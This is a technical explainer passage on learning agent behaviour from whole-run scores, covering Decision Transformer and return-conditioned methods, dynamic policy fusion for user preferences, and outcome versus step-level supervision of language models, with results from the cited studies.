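The transformer may not be essential. *RvS* (2021) describes a simpler version in which a small network takes only the current state and the desired return as input. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), this version matches Decision Transformer on most simulated walking and running tasks.

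### One score instead of a running return

A person who scores only whole runs provides no running return. For the ten-step drive that spends steps 4 to 8 in the third lane, the network would see these values:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return-to-go with a reward for each step | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Return-to-go with one final score | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

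The constant value is convenient because nobody has to score the agent while it drives. But the network learns the last two steps as part of a drive worth 5, although those steps earned nothing. It also can't infer how many points the car has already earned unless its input includes the earlier steps or a summary of them, such as a count of steps in the third lane.

Chen and colleagues tested this by moving all of a run's reward to its last step. On a scale where 100 is an expert's level, Decision Transformer's average across three datasets for a simulated hopping robot fell only from 86 to 82. The average for CQL, a standard algorithm that learns values from step rewards, fell from 73 to 5. The simulator calculated each run's total reward exactly, so the test doesn't show how well the method handles errors in a person's scores.

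With one score per run, the label mainly identifies the good runs. Omori, Dong and Ross (2025), in *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, therefore tried *filtered behaviour cloning*, which keeps the best 10% of runs and trains a small network to copy them. It beat Decision Transformer on seven of nine datasets, averaging 78.2 to 75.4. One dataset accounts for most of that difference, so the two methods are probably about equally good. Decision Transformer took about three times as long to train.

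### The risky route

Suppose an agent can take a risky route, which scores 10 one time in ten and otherwise 0, or a safe route, which always scores 6. The recorded agent chose between them at random:

| Route | Runs | Scored 10 | Scored 6 | Scored 0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 50 | 5 | 0 | 45 | 1 |
| Safe | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 6 |

All five runs that scored 10 took the risky route. An agent that asks for 10 therefore always takes it, and averages 1. In general, the probability of action $a$ in state $s$ when the agent asks for a score $g$ is

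$$\pi(a \mid s, g) = \beta(a \mid s)\,\frac{P(g \mid s, a)}{P(g \mid s)}$$

where $\beta$ is the policy that produced the data. For the risky route, this is $0.5 \times 0.1 / 0.05 = 1$. More data would not change the result.

Copying the best runs has the same weakness. The best ten runs are five risky ones and five safe ones, so an agent that copies them averages 3.5. Least squares with one value per route avoids the problem because it estimates each route's average, 1 and 6.

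Here the designer could ask for 6 instead. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022) show in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* that sometimes no request works. Suppose one method succeeds 90% of the time and another 10%, but the recorded agent used the better method in only 10 of 100 runs. Each method then has nine successes. An agent trained on these runs and asked for success uses each method half the time, so it succeeds in 50% of its attempts. The same problem could easily occur with thumbs-up labels.

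Errors in a person's scores act like luck. If a user always scores one route 8 but scores another anywhere from 2 to 10, all the 10s come from the second route.

### When a request is reliable

Brandfonbrener and colleagues proved that the agent gets close to the return it asks for under three conditions:

- From every starting state, at least a share $\alpha$ of the recorded runs achieved that return.
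- At each step, the next state and the reward differ from their usual values with a probability of at most $\varepsilon$.
- The agent lowers its request by each reward it receives.

For runs of $H$ steps with rewards between 0 and 1, the expected shortfall is then at most

$$\varepsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + 2\right)H^2$$

Suppose 1 in 20 of the 50-step drives achieved the requested return. If one step in 10,000 has an unusual result, the shortfall is at most 5.5 points out of 50. If one step in 1,000 does, the bound is 55, which guarantees nothing because it exceeds the 50 points available. Random starting positions are not a problem as long as good runs exist from each of them.

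With one final score, the request stays constant until the end. The second condition is harder to meet, because the state then has to include everything the score depends on.

*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) shows that, with unlimited data, an agent can reliably achieve a result if and only if knowing that a run achieved it reveals nothing about how chance events turned out. A score of 10 on the risky route fails this test because it reveals that the gamble succeeded.

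Their fix, ESPER, replaces each run's score with an average over similar runs. One network sorts the runs into groups that reflect what the agent did. A second network is trained to predict the environment's responses from the groups, while the first is trained to make the groups useless for that prediction. In the route example, ideal groups would be "risky", with an average score of 1, and "safe", with an average of 6. The highest score available to request is then 6, and requesting it leads to the safe route.

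In a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, ESPER won 81% of games and Decision Transformer won 57%. But ESPER was trained on five million recorded steps, and it did worse with fewer. With only 300 scored drives, a designer who knows which choices matter could group the drives by hand.

### Joining good parts of different runs

Suppose every recorded drive from depot A reaches a junction, turns left into a traffic jam and scores 0. Drives from depot B reach the same junction, turn right and score 10. A car from A should turn right too, but no recorded drive from A did. Finding this route requires combining the first part of a drive from A with the last part of a drive from B, which is called *trajectory stitching*. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes difficulty with stitching as the central limitation of Decision Transformers.

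*Dynamic programming* handles such cases by computing each state's value from the values of the states that can follow it. The junction is worth 10 because turning right there leads to a score of 10, so driving to it from A is also worth 10. A network that looks up whole-run scores has no example of a drive from A that scores 10.

A network without a memory may still succeed by accident. It copies the usual behaviour as far as the junction, where the data includes examples that scored 10. Decision Transformer's input also shows that the car came from A, so it turns left, as every such car did. Brandfonbrener and colleagues found this pattern in a simulated navigation task. A small network without a memory did almost as well as dynamic programming, while Decision Transformer failed completely. When they added runs that headed the wrong way from the start, the small network failed too.

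One fix is to give the network value estimates instead of the raw return. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes several methods that do this, including Q-learning Decision Transformer, which computes the estimates with dynamic programming.

### Combining a sequence model with a learned reward

Stitching can also do harm when the step rewards come from a model of the user's preferences. If the model overrates one stretch of road, dynamic programming may build a new route around it. Tu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, use Decision Transformer's reluctance to stitch as a safeguard. Their method, DTR, works as follows:

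1. Several reward models learn from people's comparisons of clips. DTR rescales each model's rewards, averages them, and uses the result to label a much larger set of runs that nobody has judged.
2. A Decision Transformer learns to copy the recorded actions, given the return-to-go under these rewards. A second network learns Q-values by dynamic programming. The policy gradually puts more weight on actions with high Q-values as training goes on.
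3. When the agent acts, it considers five requests, from half to twice the best return in the data, and takes the suggested action with the highest Q-value. It lowers each request by a fixed amount per step, because no true rewards arrive.

Tu and colleagues used crowdworkers' comparisons, up to 2,000 pairs per task. The table gives the average results, where 100 is roughly an expert's level:

| Method | Walking and running (nine datasets) | Robot hand (six datasets) |
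|---|---|---|
| Dynamic programming (IQL) with learned rewards | 73.3 | 38.1 |
| Decision Transformer with learned rewards | 67.5 | 41.3 |
| An earlier combination of the two approaches (QT) | 78.3 | 41.1 |
| DTR | 82.9 | 49.1 |

DTR scored highest on five of the nine walking and running datasets. Its average fell to 79.6 when the weight on Q-values stayed constant, and to 80.3 without reward rescaling. The combination therefore seems to help, although some of the results for rival methods came from other papers, whose set-ups may have differed.

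DTR doesn't skip the reward function, but it needs people's judgements only to fit one. Scores for whole runs could serve the same purpose.

### From language models to robots

Hu, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Language Models with Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, applied the idea to a language model with 8 billion parameters. They put a score before each of about 100,000 training answers, trained the model to produce the answer from the question and score, and then asked it for answers with a score of 5. The scores came from a reward model trained on people's comparisons, so nobody rated the answers directly.

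GPT-4 rated the resulting answers at 7.06 out of 10 on average, compared with 7.02 for PPO and 6.45 for the model before either kind of training. Training took 90 GPU hours instead of 730, though Hu and colleagues note that their PPO system was not fully optimised. The difference in quality from PPO is too small to matter, so the main advantage was the shorter training. Requesting a low score could produce an irrelevant answer instead of a slightly worse one. When asked for a score of −5 on a question about time management, the model replied with a programming exercise.

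Other methods learn from ratings of single answers without putting a score in the prompt. Kahneman-Tversky Optimisation (KTO), introduced in 2024, makes the model more likely to produce answers that people marked as good and less likely to produce those they marked as bad. The user doesn't have to compare two answers, and the designer doesn't have to choose a score to ask for.

Recent methods in robotics condition the policy on a label for each action instead of a score for the whole trajectory. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, start with a label for the outcome of each attempt. A value network learns to predict how far the robot is from success at each moment. The learner then estimates each action's advantage, marks the action as good or not, and trains the policy on all the data with this mark as an extra input. When the robot is in use, the policy receives the "good" mark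 as input.

On some of the hardest tasks, the method more than doubled the number the robots completed in a given time and roughly halved their failures. The policy had already trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, so these results don't show what a small project could achieve.

This approach can also solve the risky-route problem. The average score before the choice is 3.5, so the risky turn has an advantage of −2.5 and the safe one +2.5. However, the advantage estimate has to stop before the gamble is decided. If it includes the final score, the five lucky runs have an advantage of +6.5 and count as good along with the 50 safe ones, so the agent takes the risky route 9% of the time.

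Two papers from 2026 change how labels are assigned. *ROVE* marks the 30% of actions with the highest advantage as good, while *ALIGN* trains a model to predict the category without first calculating a number.

### With a few hundred scored runs

The closest test to learning from a few hundred human verdicts is a game in which an agent must pick up a key early on to open a door at the end. Chen and colleagues trained on 1,000 random runs, of which only about 30 would have succeeded. Decision Transformer then succeeded in 72% of attempts, compared with 70% for a method that copied only the successful runs and 13% for CQL. Brandfonbrener and colleagues also found that Decision Transformer beat dynamic programming on a pen-turning task with only 25 human demonstrations, though those demonstrations were already good and had a reward for every step.

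Copying only the best runs can leave too little data. The best tenth of 300 fifty-step drives contains 1,500 steps. In the Atari game Pong, with 500,000 recorded steps, copying the best 10% scored 2.5 and Decision Transformer scored 106. A network can still learn how to control the agent from mediocre runs, so training on all the runs is worthwhile if copying only the best ones produces clumsy behaviour.

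A simple reward function uses the scores better when the preference has a few separate parts. Suppose a drive passes ten junctions, the right turn at each is worth a point, and the recorded agent turned at random. Among 300 drives, about three would score 9 and probably none would score 10. An agent that copied the best 30, making each turn as often as they did, would average about 7.7. Least squares could identify all ten right turns from the same scores. (Always making the more common turn would nearly always work here too, so it matters how the agent chooses its actions.)

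Asking for a high score therefore suits a user whose recorded runs include good ones from every starting position, whose scores are repeatable, and whose task involves little luck. It is especially useful without a simulator, because training needs only the recorded runs. Copying the best 10% to 20% of runs is a sensible first attempt. The user can then score 20 new runs by the trained agent, which takes about 11 minutes for 30-second runs. If the new runs score well below the copied ones on average, the cause may be luck, scoring errors or poor copying, and fitting a reward function is the safer choice.

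## Adding a user's preference to an agent already trained

A user who wants the car in the third lane still wants it to drive fast and avoid crashes, and the speed-trained agent already does both fairly well. *Dynamic policy fusion*, which Palattuparambil and colleagues proposed in 2024 and later revised, keeps that agent and changes only how it chooses its actions. The user scores runs saved from the agent's original training, a sequence model learns an intent policy from the scores, and a formula combines this policy with the task policy at every step. Palattuparambil and colleagues call the method "zero-shot" because the agent doesn't have to collect new runs.

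### From saved runs to an intent policy

The task policy comes from a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates the Q-value $Q(s,a)$ of each action for the original task. Palattuparambil and colleagues sampled 2,000 runs from its training and scored them with a program. They then used RUDDER's losses to train an LSTM to predict a run's score after each state and action. The LSTM's prediction $Q'(s,a)$ serves as the Q-value for what the user wants.

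A *Boltzmann distribution* turns each set of Q-values into a policy. For the intent, it is

$$\pi_\psi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q'(s,a)/T_\psi}}{\sum_b e^{Q'(s,b)/T_\psi}}$$

and the task policy $\pi_\phi$ has the same form, with $Q$ and its own temperature $T_\phi$. The *temperature* sets how strongly the policy favours the action with the highest value. If there are two actions and one has a predicted score 2.2 points higher, a temperature of 1 gives that action a probability of 0.9. At a temperature of 5.4, the probability falls to 0.6.

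### One improvement over the old behaviour

The LSTM learns only from old runs, so at best its prediction for an action is the average score of runs in which the old agent took that action and then carried on as usual. An agent that picks the action with the highest prediction makes one improvement to the old behaviour, which may fall short of the best behaviour for the user.

For example, a car can take road A, which always leads to a score of 4, or road B, which leads to a junction where one exit scores 10 and the other scores 0. The old agent took the better exit one time in five, so the predictions are 4 for road A and 2 for road B, and the intent policy takes road A. A learner that repeated the process would do better. After the first improvement, it would always take the better exit if it reached the junction. Road B would then be worth 10, so after the second improvement it would choose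 road B.

*Regularized Behavior Value Estimation* (2021) confirms that a single improvement isn't guaranteed to produce the best behaviour, and gives conditions under which it is. In practice, repeated improvement is often worse. *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation* (Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues, 2021) compared the two on fixed data from simulated robots. With data from a mediocre hopping robot, a single improvement scored 83.3 and repeated improvement scored 54.2. Repeated improvement did better with data from a cheetah that moved at random, scoring 16.3 against 6.9. Repeated improvement can do worse because it has to estimate the value of policies that differ from the one in the data, and each round builds on the errors of the last. Brandfonbrener and colleagues recommend a single improvement when the old behaviour is fairly good but the data cover few alternatives, and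 repeated improvement when the data are plentiful and varied.

Saved training runs vary more than a finished agent's runs because they include early, clumsy attempts. The DQN also kept choosing at least 10% of its actions at random. This variety matters if the finished agent rarely does what the user wants, as in one of the navigation tests below, where it entered the user's preferred region in only about one run in twelve.

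Several small improvements can also work better than one large one. Choi, Cho and Hong (2026), in *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?*, trained a chain of policies, each close to the one before it. They gave an example in which two such steps reach a result that no single step of any size can. On nine simulated walking and running tasks, a chain of four averaged 79.9 at moderately large total step sizes, against 41.9 for a single step. At small total step sizes, the averages were 69.1 and 66.6. Longer chains did not always help, and with another way of updating the policy they failed on some tasks where a single step did well. Small steps would not solve the two-road example either if the predictions stayed the same, because road B would still have a value of 2.

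### Multiplying the two policies

Dynamic policy fusion combines the policies by taking the square root of their product:

$$\pi_f(a \mid s) = \frac{1}{Z}\sqrt{\pi_\phi(a \mid s)\,\pi_\psi(a \mid s)}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose an agent can head for its target or turn off towards a checkpoint that the user likes. The task policy gives these actions probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the intent policy gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The products are 0.08 and 0.18, and their square roots are 0.28 and 0.42. Dividing by the sum gives 0.40 and 0.60, so the agent turns off. If a higher temperature softens the intent policy to 0.4 and 0.6, the result is 0.62 and 0.38, and the agent heads for the target.

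Multiplication favours actions that both policies accept. In the next example, changing lanes to the right would hit another car:

| Action | Task policy | Intent policy | Average | Fused policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in lane | 0.55 | 0.01 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Slow down | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| Change lanes to the right | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.41 | 0.20 |

An agent that averaged the two policies would change lanes, while the fused policy slows down.

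Palattuparambil and colleagues take the square root of the product so that fusion has no effect when the two policies agree. If both policies give two actions probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the square root gives 0.8 and 0.2, while the plain product, once normalised, gives 0.94 and 0.06. But in their experiments the agent always takes the most probable action, which is the same with or without the square root, so the plain product would have led to the same behaviour.

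Taking logarithms shows that the agent picks the action with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + \frac{T_\phi}{T_\psi}\,Q'(s,a)$$

The ratio of temperatures sets how much task reward a point of the user's score is worth, so it plays the same role as the lane bonus that users find hard to choose. In the highway experiment, this weight could vary from 0.12 to 2. The preference's influence also depends on the user's scoring scale. If a user scores drives from 0 to 10 instead of counting up to 50 steps, the predictions are one-fifth as large, and so is the preference's influence at the same temperatures.

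The two Q-values are also based on different assumptions about the agent's later behavior. $Q$ is computed as if the agent will follow the task policy from the next step on, and $Q'$ as if it will behave as it did in the old runs, but the fused agent does neither. For instance, $Q$ for a move into the third lane is computed as if the car would leave again as soon as another lane was faster.

Palattuparambil and colleagues prove a bound on how far the fused policy can diverge from the task policy. Under this fusion rule, the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the task policy is

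$$KL(\pi_\phi \,\|\, \pi_f) = \tfrac{1}{2}KL(\pi_\phi \,\|\, \pi_\psi) + \ln Z$$

Since $Z$ is at most 1, the fused policy diverges at most half as much as the intent policy does. This limits how much the action probabilities change in each state, but the agent may still perform worse, because a single different action can cause a crash.

### Why fixed fusion goes in circles

With fixed temperatures, the fused agent may never finish its task. The intent policy can favour the checkpoint just as strongly after the agent has visited it, so the agent keeps going back.

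The program encouraged circling by giving a point for every visit. An LSTM can learn that a user wants only one visit, but only from scores that reflect this preference. If every visit earns a point, the designer has to decide how many visits are enough.

Dynamic fusion does this by tracking how well the agent has served the preference so far. At each step, it compares the predicted score for the chosen action with the average over all available actions:

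$$r'_t = Q'(s_t, a_t) - \operatorname{mean}_b\, Q'(s_t, b)$$

(The paper starts from the change in prediction since the previous step, but the previous prediction cancels when the average is subtracted.) The running total of these differences, $g$, sets the temperature:

$$T_\psi = \max\left(T_{\min},\ \frac{T_{\max}}{1 + e^{-(g - \eta)}}\right)$$

When $g$ rises above the threshold $\eta$, the temperature rises past half its maximum, the intent policy flattens out, and the task policy takes over. If the agent neglects the preference, $g$ falls and the intent policy becomes sharper. The table applies the settings for the navigation task ($T_{\min} = 1$, $T_{\max} = 10$, $\eta = 0$) to the checkpoint example, with a difference of 2.2 points between the predicted scores:

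| Running total $g$ | Temperature | Intent policy's probability of turning off | Fused probability of turning off |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2.2 | 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| −1.1 | 2.5 | 0.71 | 0.44 |
| 0 (start) | 5.0 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| 1.1 | 7.5 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| 2.2 | 9.0 | 0.56 | 0.36 |

The agent starts at a temperature of 5 and heads for the target. Each step toward it subtracts 1.1 from $g$, so after two steps the temperature is down to 1 and the agent changes direction. That step adds 1.1 to $g$, and the agent follows the task policy again. If the predicted values never changed, the agent would alternate between the two directions. In a real run they change with the agent's position, but the example shows that the temperature rule responds to past steps and does not plan a detour.

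### Results in three environments

In the *2D Navigation* task, an agent has 20 steps to reach a target, and the user wants it to visit one region, avoid another, or both. Palattuparambil and colleagues compared dynamic fusion with four alternatives: the task policy alone, the intent policy alone, fixed fusion, and a new DQN trained on a combination of both rewards. The table shows average visits per run and the share of runs that reached the target:

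| Method | Prefer: visits | Prefer: reached target | Avoid: visits | Avoid: reached target | Both: preferred / avoided visits | Both: reached target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task policy | 0.09 | 100% | 0.09 | 100% | 0.05 / 0.18 | 100% |
| Intent policy | 6.55 | 1% | 0.00 | 29% | 2.79 / 0.00 | 1% |
| Combined reward | 9.58 | 0% | 0.03 | 89% | 0.19 / 0.12 | 40% |
| Fixed fusion | 3.79 | 60% | 0.01 | 100% | 1.12 / 0.00 | 89% |
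| Dynamic fusion | 1.46 | 100% | 0.01 | 100% | 0.27 / 0.00 | 100% |

Dynamic fusion was clearly the best compromise when the user's only preference was to visit a region. When the only preference was to avoid a region, fixed fusion did just as well, but the test was easy because even the task policy entered that region in fewer than one run in ten. When the user had both preferences, dynamic fusion averaged 0.27 visits to the preferred region, so at least 73% of its runs never went there. A user who cares a lot about the visit might well choose fixed fusion, which averaged 1.12 visits and still reached the target in 89% of runs.

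On the highway, the user prefers the third lane, wants to avoid the first, or both:

| Preference | Method | Steps in third lane (of 50) | Steps in first lane (of 50) | Drives with a crash | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefer third | Task policy | 10.9 | – | 7% | 40.3 |
| | Intent policy | 31.8 | – | 30% | 28.5 |
| | Combined reward | 11.6 | – | 7% | 38.1 |
| | Dynamic fusion | 29.9 | – | 6% | 39.3 |
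| Avoid first | Task policy | – | 10.6 | 11% | 39.6 |
| | Intent policy | – | 0.0 | 73% | 18.4 |
| | Combined reward | – | 5.8 | 14% | 37.4 |
| | Dynamic fusion | – | 0.2 | 9% | 38.8 |
| Both | Task policy | 11.8 | 9.6 | 8% | 40.1 |
| | Intent policy | 26.3 | 0.0 | 50% | 24.7 |
| | Combined reward | 12.6 | 12.4 | 7% | 37.0 |
| | Dynamic fusion | 25.2 | 0.3 | 7% | 39.2 |

These are the method's best results. With both preferences, dynamic fusion more than doubled the time in the third lane and almost eliminated the time in the first, while the task score fell by only about 2%. Each figure comes from 200 drives, so crash rates of 7% and 8% differ by two drives.

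The paper gives the threshold $\eta$ for these results as 0, but the dynamic-fusion figures match those it lists elsewhere for a threshold of 2. The difference matters when repeating the experiment. With the highway settings, a drive would start with an intent temperature of 2.5 for a threshold of 0 and about 0.6 for a threshold of 2, so the preference would initially be about four times as influential with the higher threshold. Higher thresholds also led to more time in the preferred lane.

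Palattuparambil and colleagues did not test fixed fusion on the highway. A car can stay in the third lane and still make progress, so the circling that makes fixed fusion fail in navigation may not occur there, and a well-chosen fixed temperature might work as well as their method.

In Pong, the user prefers certain paddle positions. The task policy kept the paddle there 8% of the time and scored 0.57, where a win counts as 1, a loss as 0 and an unfinished game as 0.5. Dynamic fusion kept it there 56% of the time and scored 0.48. The intent policy reached 90% and the combined reward 42%, but both scored 0. The task policy did little better than the 0.5 an agent would score by never finishing a game, so this is weak evidence that fusion can preserve skill.

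The other fixed rules remain untested in these environments. In *Policy Fusion For Adaptive And Customizable Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Sestini, Kuhnle and Bagdanov (2021) found that an average of two policies, weighted by certainty, worked significantly better than other fixed rules in two environments. Palattuparambil and colleagues describe this rule but report no results for it.

### A user who never makes mistakes

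A program, rather than people, gave the 2,000 scores in these experiments, and it made no errors. A person would make mistakes and would need about 19 hours to watch that many 30-second runs and spend 4 seconds scoring each. The method did worse with fewer scores. The Pong model learned from 50-step snippets, so only the shorter tasks tested learning from whole runs.

A count of steps in a lane is the easiest kind of score to learn from. Least squares with one value per lane could recover the scoring rule from a handful of exact scores, without an LSTM. The learner could then calculate the reward for every step of the saved runs and train an intent policy on them by dynamic programming. This would allow more than one round of improvement over the old behaviour, still without new interaction. The paper does not compare the LSTM with this simpler approach.

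The method calculates a predicted score for every available action at every step. This is easy with the four moves in the navigation task or the five actions on the highway, but a steering wheel has a continuous range of angles. The designer would have to limit the choice to a few angles or combine the policies another way.

The claim that no new interaction is needed also applies only to learning. Choosing a temperature still requires interaction, because the temperatures differed between the navigation and highway tasks and a designer has to run the fused agent to see whether a setting works.

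### Retraining on both rewards

The most direct alternative is to add the user's reward to the task reward and train the agent again. The poor combined-reward results above don't test this properly. To avoid new interaction, Palattuparambil and colleagues gave the saved runs new rewards and trained a new DQN on them. An agent trained this way can't try actions missing from its data, so it can't correct its estimates when it overvalues them.

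The main comparison weighted the two rewards equally, which was also a poor choice for the highway. Raising the weight from 0.5 to 0.7 increased the time in the third lane from 11.6 to 23.7 steps, while the task score stayed about the same. (The paper's appendices are inconsistent about which reward the weight multiplies, but the results fit a larger weight on the user's reward.) Dynamic fusion was still better, with 29.9 steps and a slightly higher score.

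In navigation, the combined reward may have favoured the wrong behaviour. Reaching the target earns one point and ends the run, while the agent can earn a reward each time it visits the preferred region. The new DQN averaged almost ten visits to that region and never reached the target.

*Residual-MPPI* (2024), which adapts trained agents with continuous actions, makes a fairer comparison by using an agent fully trained on the combined reward as the upper limit on performance. Dynamic fusion has no such reference, so it is unclear how close 25 steps in the third lane and a score of 39.2 come to the best possible compromise.

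### Training further without the old reward

Sometimes the designer has the trained policy but not the reward behind it. *Residual Policy Gradient* (2025) describes a method for this case called *residual Q-learning*, which finds the best policy for

$$\omega\, r + r_R$$

where $r$ is the unknown old reward, $r_R$ is the added reward and $\omega$ is a weight. The method assumes that the old policy maximised its reward plus a bonus for randomness, with strength $\alpha$. Such a policy satisfies

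$$\alpha \ln \pi(a \mid s) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')] - V(s)$$

where $V$ is the value of a state, $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Over a whole run, the $V$ terms cancel except for the value of the starting state, which the agent can't influence. The learner can therefore use the logarithm of the old policy's probabilities in place of the missing reward.

A reward function fitted to whole-run scores could serve as $r_R$. Unlike fusion, residual Q-learning values each action by what the adapted agent will do next, so it can plan a detour to the checkpoint and then continue to the target. However, it requires more training, and the user's reward still needs a suitable weight. *MEReQ* (2024) also uses residual Q-learning but infers the added reward from moments when a person takes over from the agent. No one has to score runs, but someone has to supervise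 the agent as it acts.

### Fine-tuning on good and bad runs

*PREFINE* (Verma, Kulur and colleagues, 2026) presents a closely related method that changes the trained policy directly and works with continuous actions. It starts with an agent that performs well but sometimes behaves unsafely, and a small set of safe and unsafe runs. For each state in a safe run, the current policy generates an alternative action, and training makes the recorded action more likely relative to the alternative. For unsafe runs, it does the opposite. Training also makes the policy copy the actions in the safe runs, and performance collapsed without this part.

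Across 12 simulated control tasks, the method reduced safety violations and catastrophic failures by 60% to 92% while the agents kept their original performance. Like dynamic fusion, it needs no new interaction. A user's scores could be used to choose the two sets of runs, for example with the top-scoring quarter as good and the bottom quarter as bad.

The method's weakness is credit assignment, because it treats every action in a safe run as better than the alternative. Verma and colleagues found contradictory labels in about 70% of comparisons early in training on the simulated cheetah, and about 62% later. On a two-legged walker, the share fell from 54% to 38%. The labels came from a cost limit in the simulator, so human error would add to this noise.

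Fine-tuning also fixes one preference in the policy, whereas fusion leaves the task policy intact, so a user can turn the preference off for a single drive. *Adaptive Alignment*, by Harland, Dazeley and colleagues, proposes another approach, in which the system learns policies for several objectives in advance and selects among them as the user's wishes change. This suits preferences the designer can foresee, such as a choice of lanes, because each objective needs its own reward during the original training.

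## Whole-answer and step-by-step labels for language models

*Outcome supervision* labels only the result of a trajectory, while *process supervision* labels each step. The largest comparison of the two comes from language models, and includes one dataset with more than a million human judgements of single steps. When a model solves a problem in writing, its answer is the trajectory and each line of reasoning is a step. The state is the problem plus everything written so far, and the action is the next line. When a model acts as an agent using software tools, the trajectory is its whole session, and a step is usually one tool call, such as a web search.

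In mathematics, a program can compare the final answer with an answer key, so labeling a whole answer takes no human time. But one wrong step usually makes the final answer wrong, so the label isn't a sum of step values. Ren and Xie give a similar example of a user who approves a run only if every step succeeds.

### Marking the first mistake

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two approaches on school word problems, using a 70-billion-parameter model. People saw each problem with a reference solution and the model's solution, and marked the model's first major mistake, meaning a step that was false or that ruled out a correct solution unless the model undid it. The researchers labelled every step before the mistake as correct and the rest as incorrect. This produced 9,856 step labels for 1,560 solutions,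 or about six per solution.

The work required skill. Only 21 of 91 candidates passed an entry test, in which they had to find the first mistake in at least three of four solutions. The researchers later discarded the work of four of the 21, which made up about a fifth of the training data, because those four disagreed too often with the others.

The step labels trained a *process reward model*, which estimates whether the steps so far are correct. An *outcome reward model* learned from final answers alone and estimates whether a solution will end correctly. Either model could then choose among 96 solutions to the same problem. The last column of the table covers only solutions with the right answer:

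| What the language model learned from | Method of choosing a solution | Wrong final answers | Right answers with flawed reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Worked solutions | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Worked solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Worked solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

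Training on final answers produced almost as many right answers as training on worked solutions, but much more flawed reasoning. In one case, the model correctly answered that a man uses 12 face masks, but stated in its reasoning that there are two days in a day.

The two reward models did about equally well, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of the labels. The outcome reward model had learned from 96 solutions to each training problem, roughly 680,000 in total. The process reward model started from that model's weights and then trained on the 1,560 labelled solutions.

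The outcome reward model was trained on outcome labels, but its predictions agreed with the human step labels more often (85% of the time) than with the outcome labels (77%). Uesato and colleagues suspect that the model finds it easier to recognise a correct step than to work out the answer. They warn that this may not hold outside mathematics, where bad steps can lead to good results more often.

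Raters also had trouble agreeing on some flaws. In the training data, which came from problems the model tended to get wrong, two raters agreed on the first mistake 92% of the time. When the final answer was right, they agreed 87% of the time on whether the reasoning was sound, but chance alone would have produced about 80% agreement because most of these solutions were sound. Human step labels are therefore least reliable at identifying flawed reasoning that leads to a right answer, which only step labels can catch.

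### A million step labels

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) collected far more labels on harder problems, which a version of GPT-4 had tried to solve. Labellers marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, and usually stopped at the first negative one. To qualify, they had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of 30 test questions. The researchers used further test questions during the project to identify labellers whose work got worse.

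The project collected 1,085,590 labels and used about 800,000 of them, covering 75,000 solutions. At 10 seconds per label, collecting all 1,085,590 would have taken about 3,000 hours. To use labeling time better, the researchers mostly showed people solutions that the current reward model rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer. In simulations, selecting solutions in a similar way made labeling about 2.6 times as efficient.

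The process reward model chose a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 test problems, picking from 1,860 solutions to each. The outcome reward model did only slightly better than taking the most common answer. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions to each, the process reward model scored 72.9%, the outcome reward model 63.8% and the most common answer 61.3%.

The two reward models had again learned from different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues ran a controlled comparison. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used their large process reward model as the labeller and trained much smaller reward models on its labels. Every small model saw the same solutions, with one of three kinds of label:

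- The large model's verdict on each step, up to the first mistake
- The large model's verdict on the whole solution, which was "correct" only if it accepted every step
- A check of the final answer against the key

Step labels worked best for every amount of data, followed by whole-solution verdicts from the large model and then final-answer checks. Final-answer checks did worse than whole-solution verdicts because they accept solutions that reach the right answer by bad reasoning. Step labels did better than whole-solution verdicts because they show where the mistake is. For a ten-step solution, the position of the first mistake, if there is one, can give up to 3.5 bits of information, while a verdict of right or wrong gives at most 1.

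The comparison held the number of solutions constant but did not equalize the effort of labelling them. As Lightman and colleagues point out, judging a solution without an answer key means looking for its first mistake anyway, so a person who rejects a proof can usually point to the faulty line with almost no extra effort. This is much less true of a drive, which a user can dislike without knowing which action spoiled it. In the lunar-lander study by Koppol and colleagues, participants found it much harder to mark part of a run than to give the run a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The success of step labels in mathematics is therefore weak evidence that they are worth the effort for personal preferences.

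The two papers seem to disagree, since only the second found that step labels led to more right answers. Lightman and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the amount of data. In their experiments too, a few step labels did about as well as many outcome labels, and step labels did better when both kinds covered the same number of solutions. They tested only how well a reward model picks from finished solutions and did not train the language model on its rewards, so their results don't show that step labels produce a better policy.

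### Step labels from sampled continuations

An answer key can also produce step labels without people. In *Math-Shepherd*, by Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), a second language model continues a partial solution several times, and a program checks each final answer. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) writes the resulting estimate for step $t$ as

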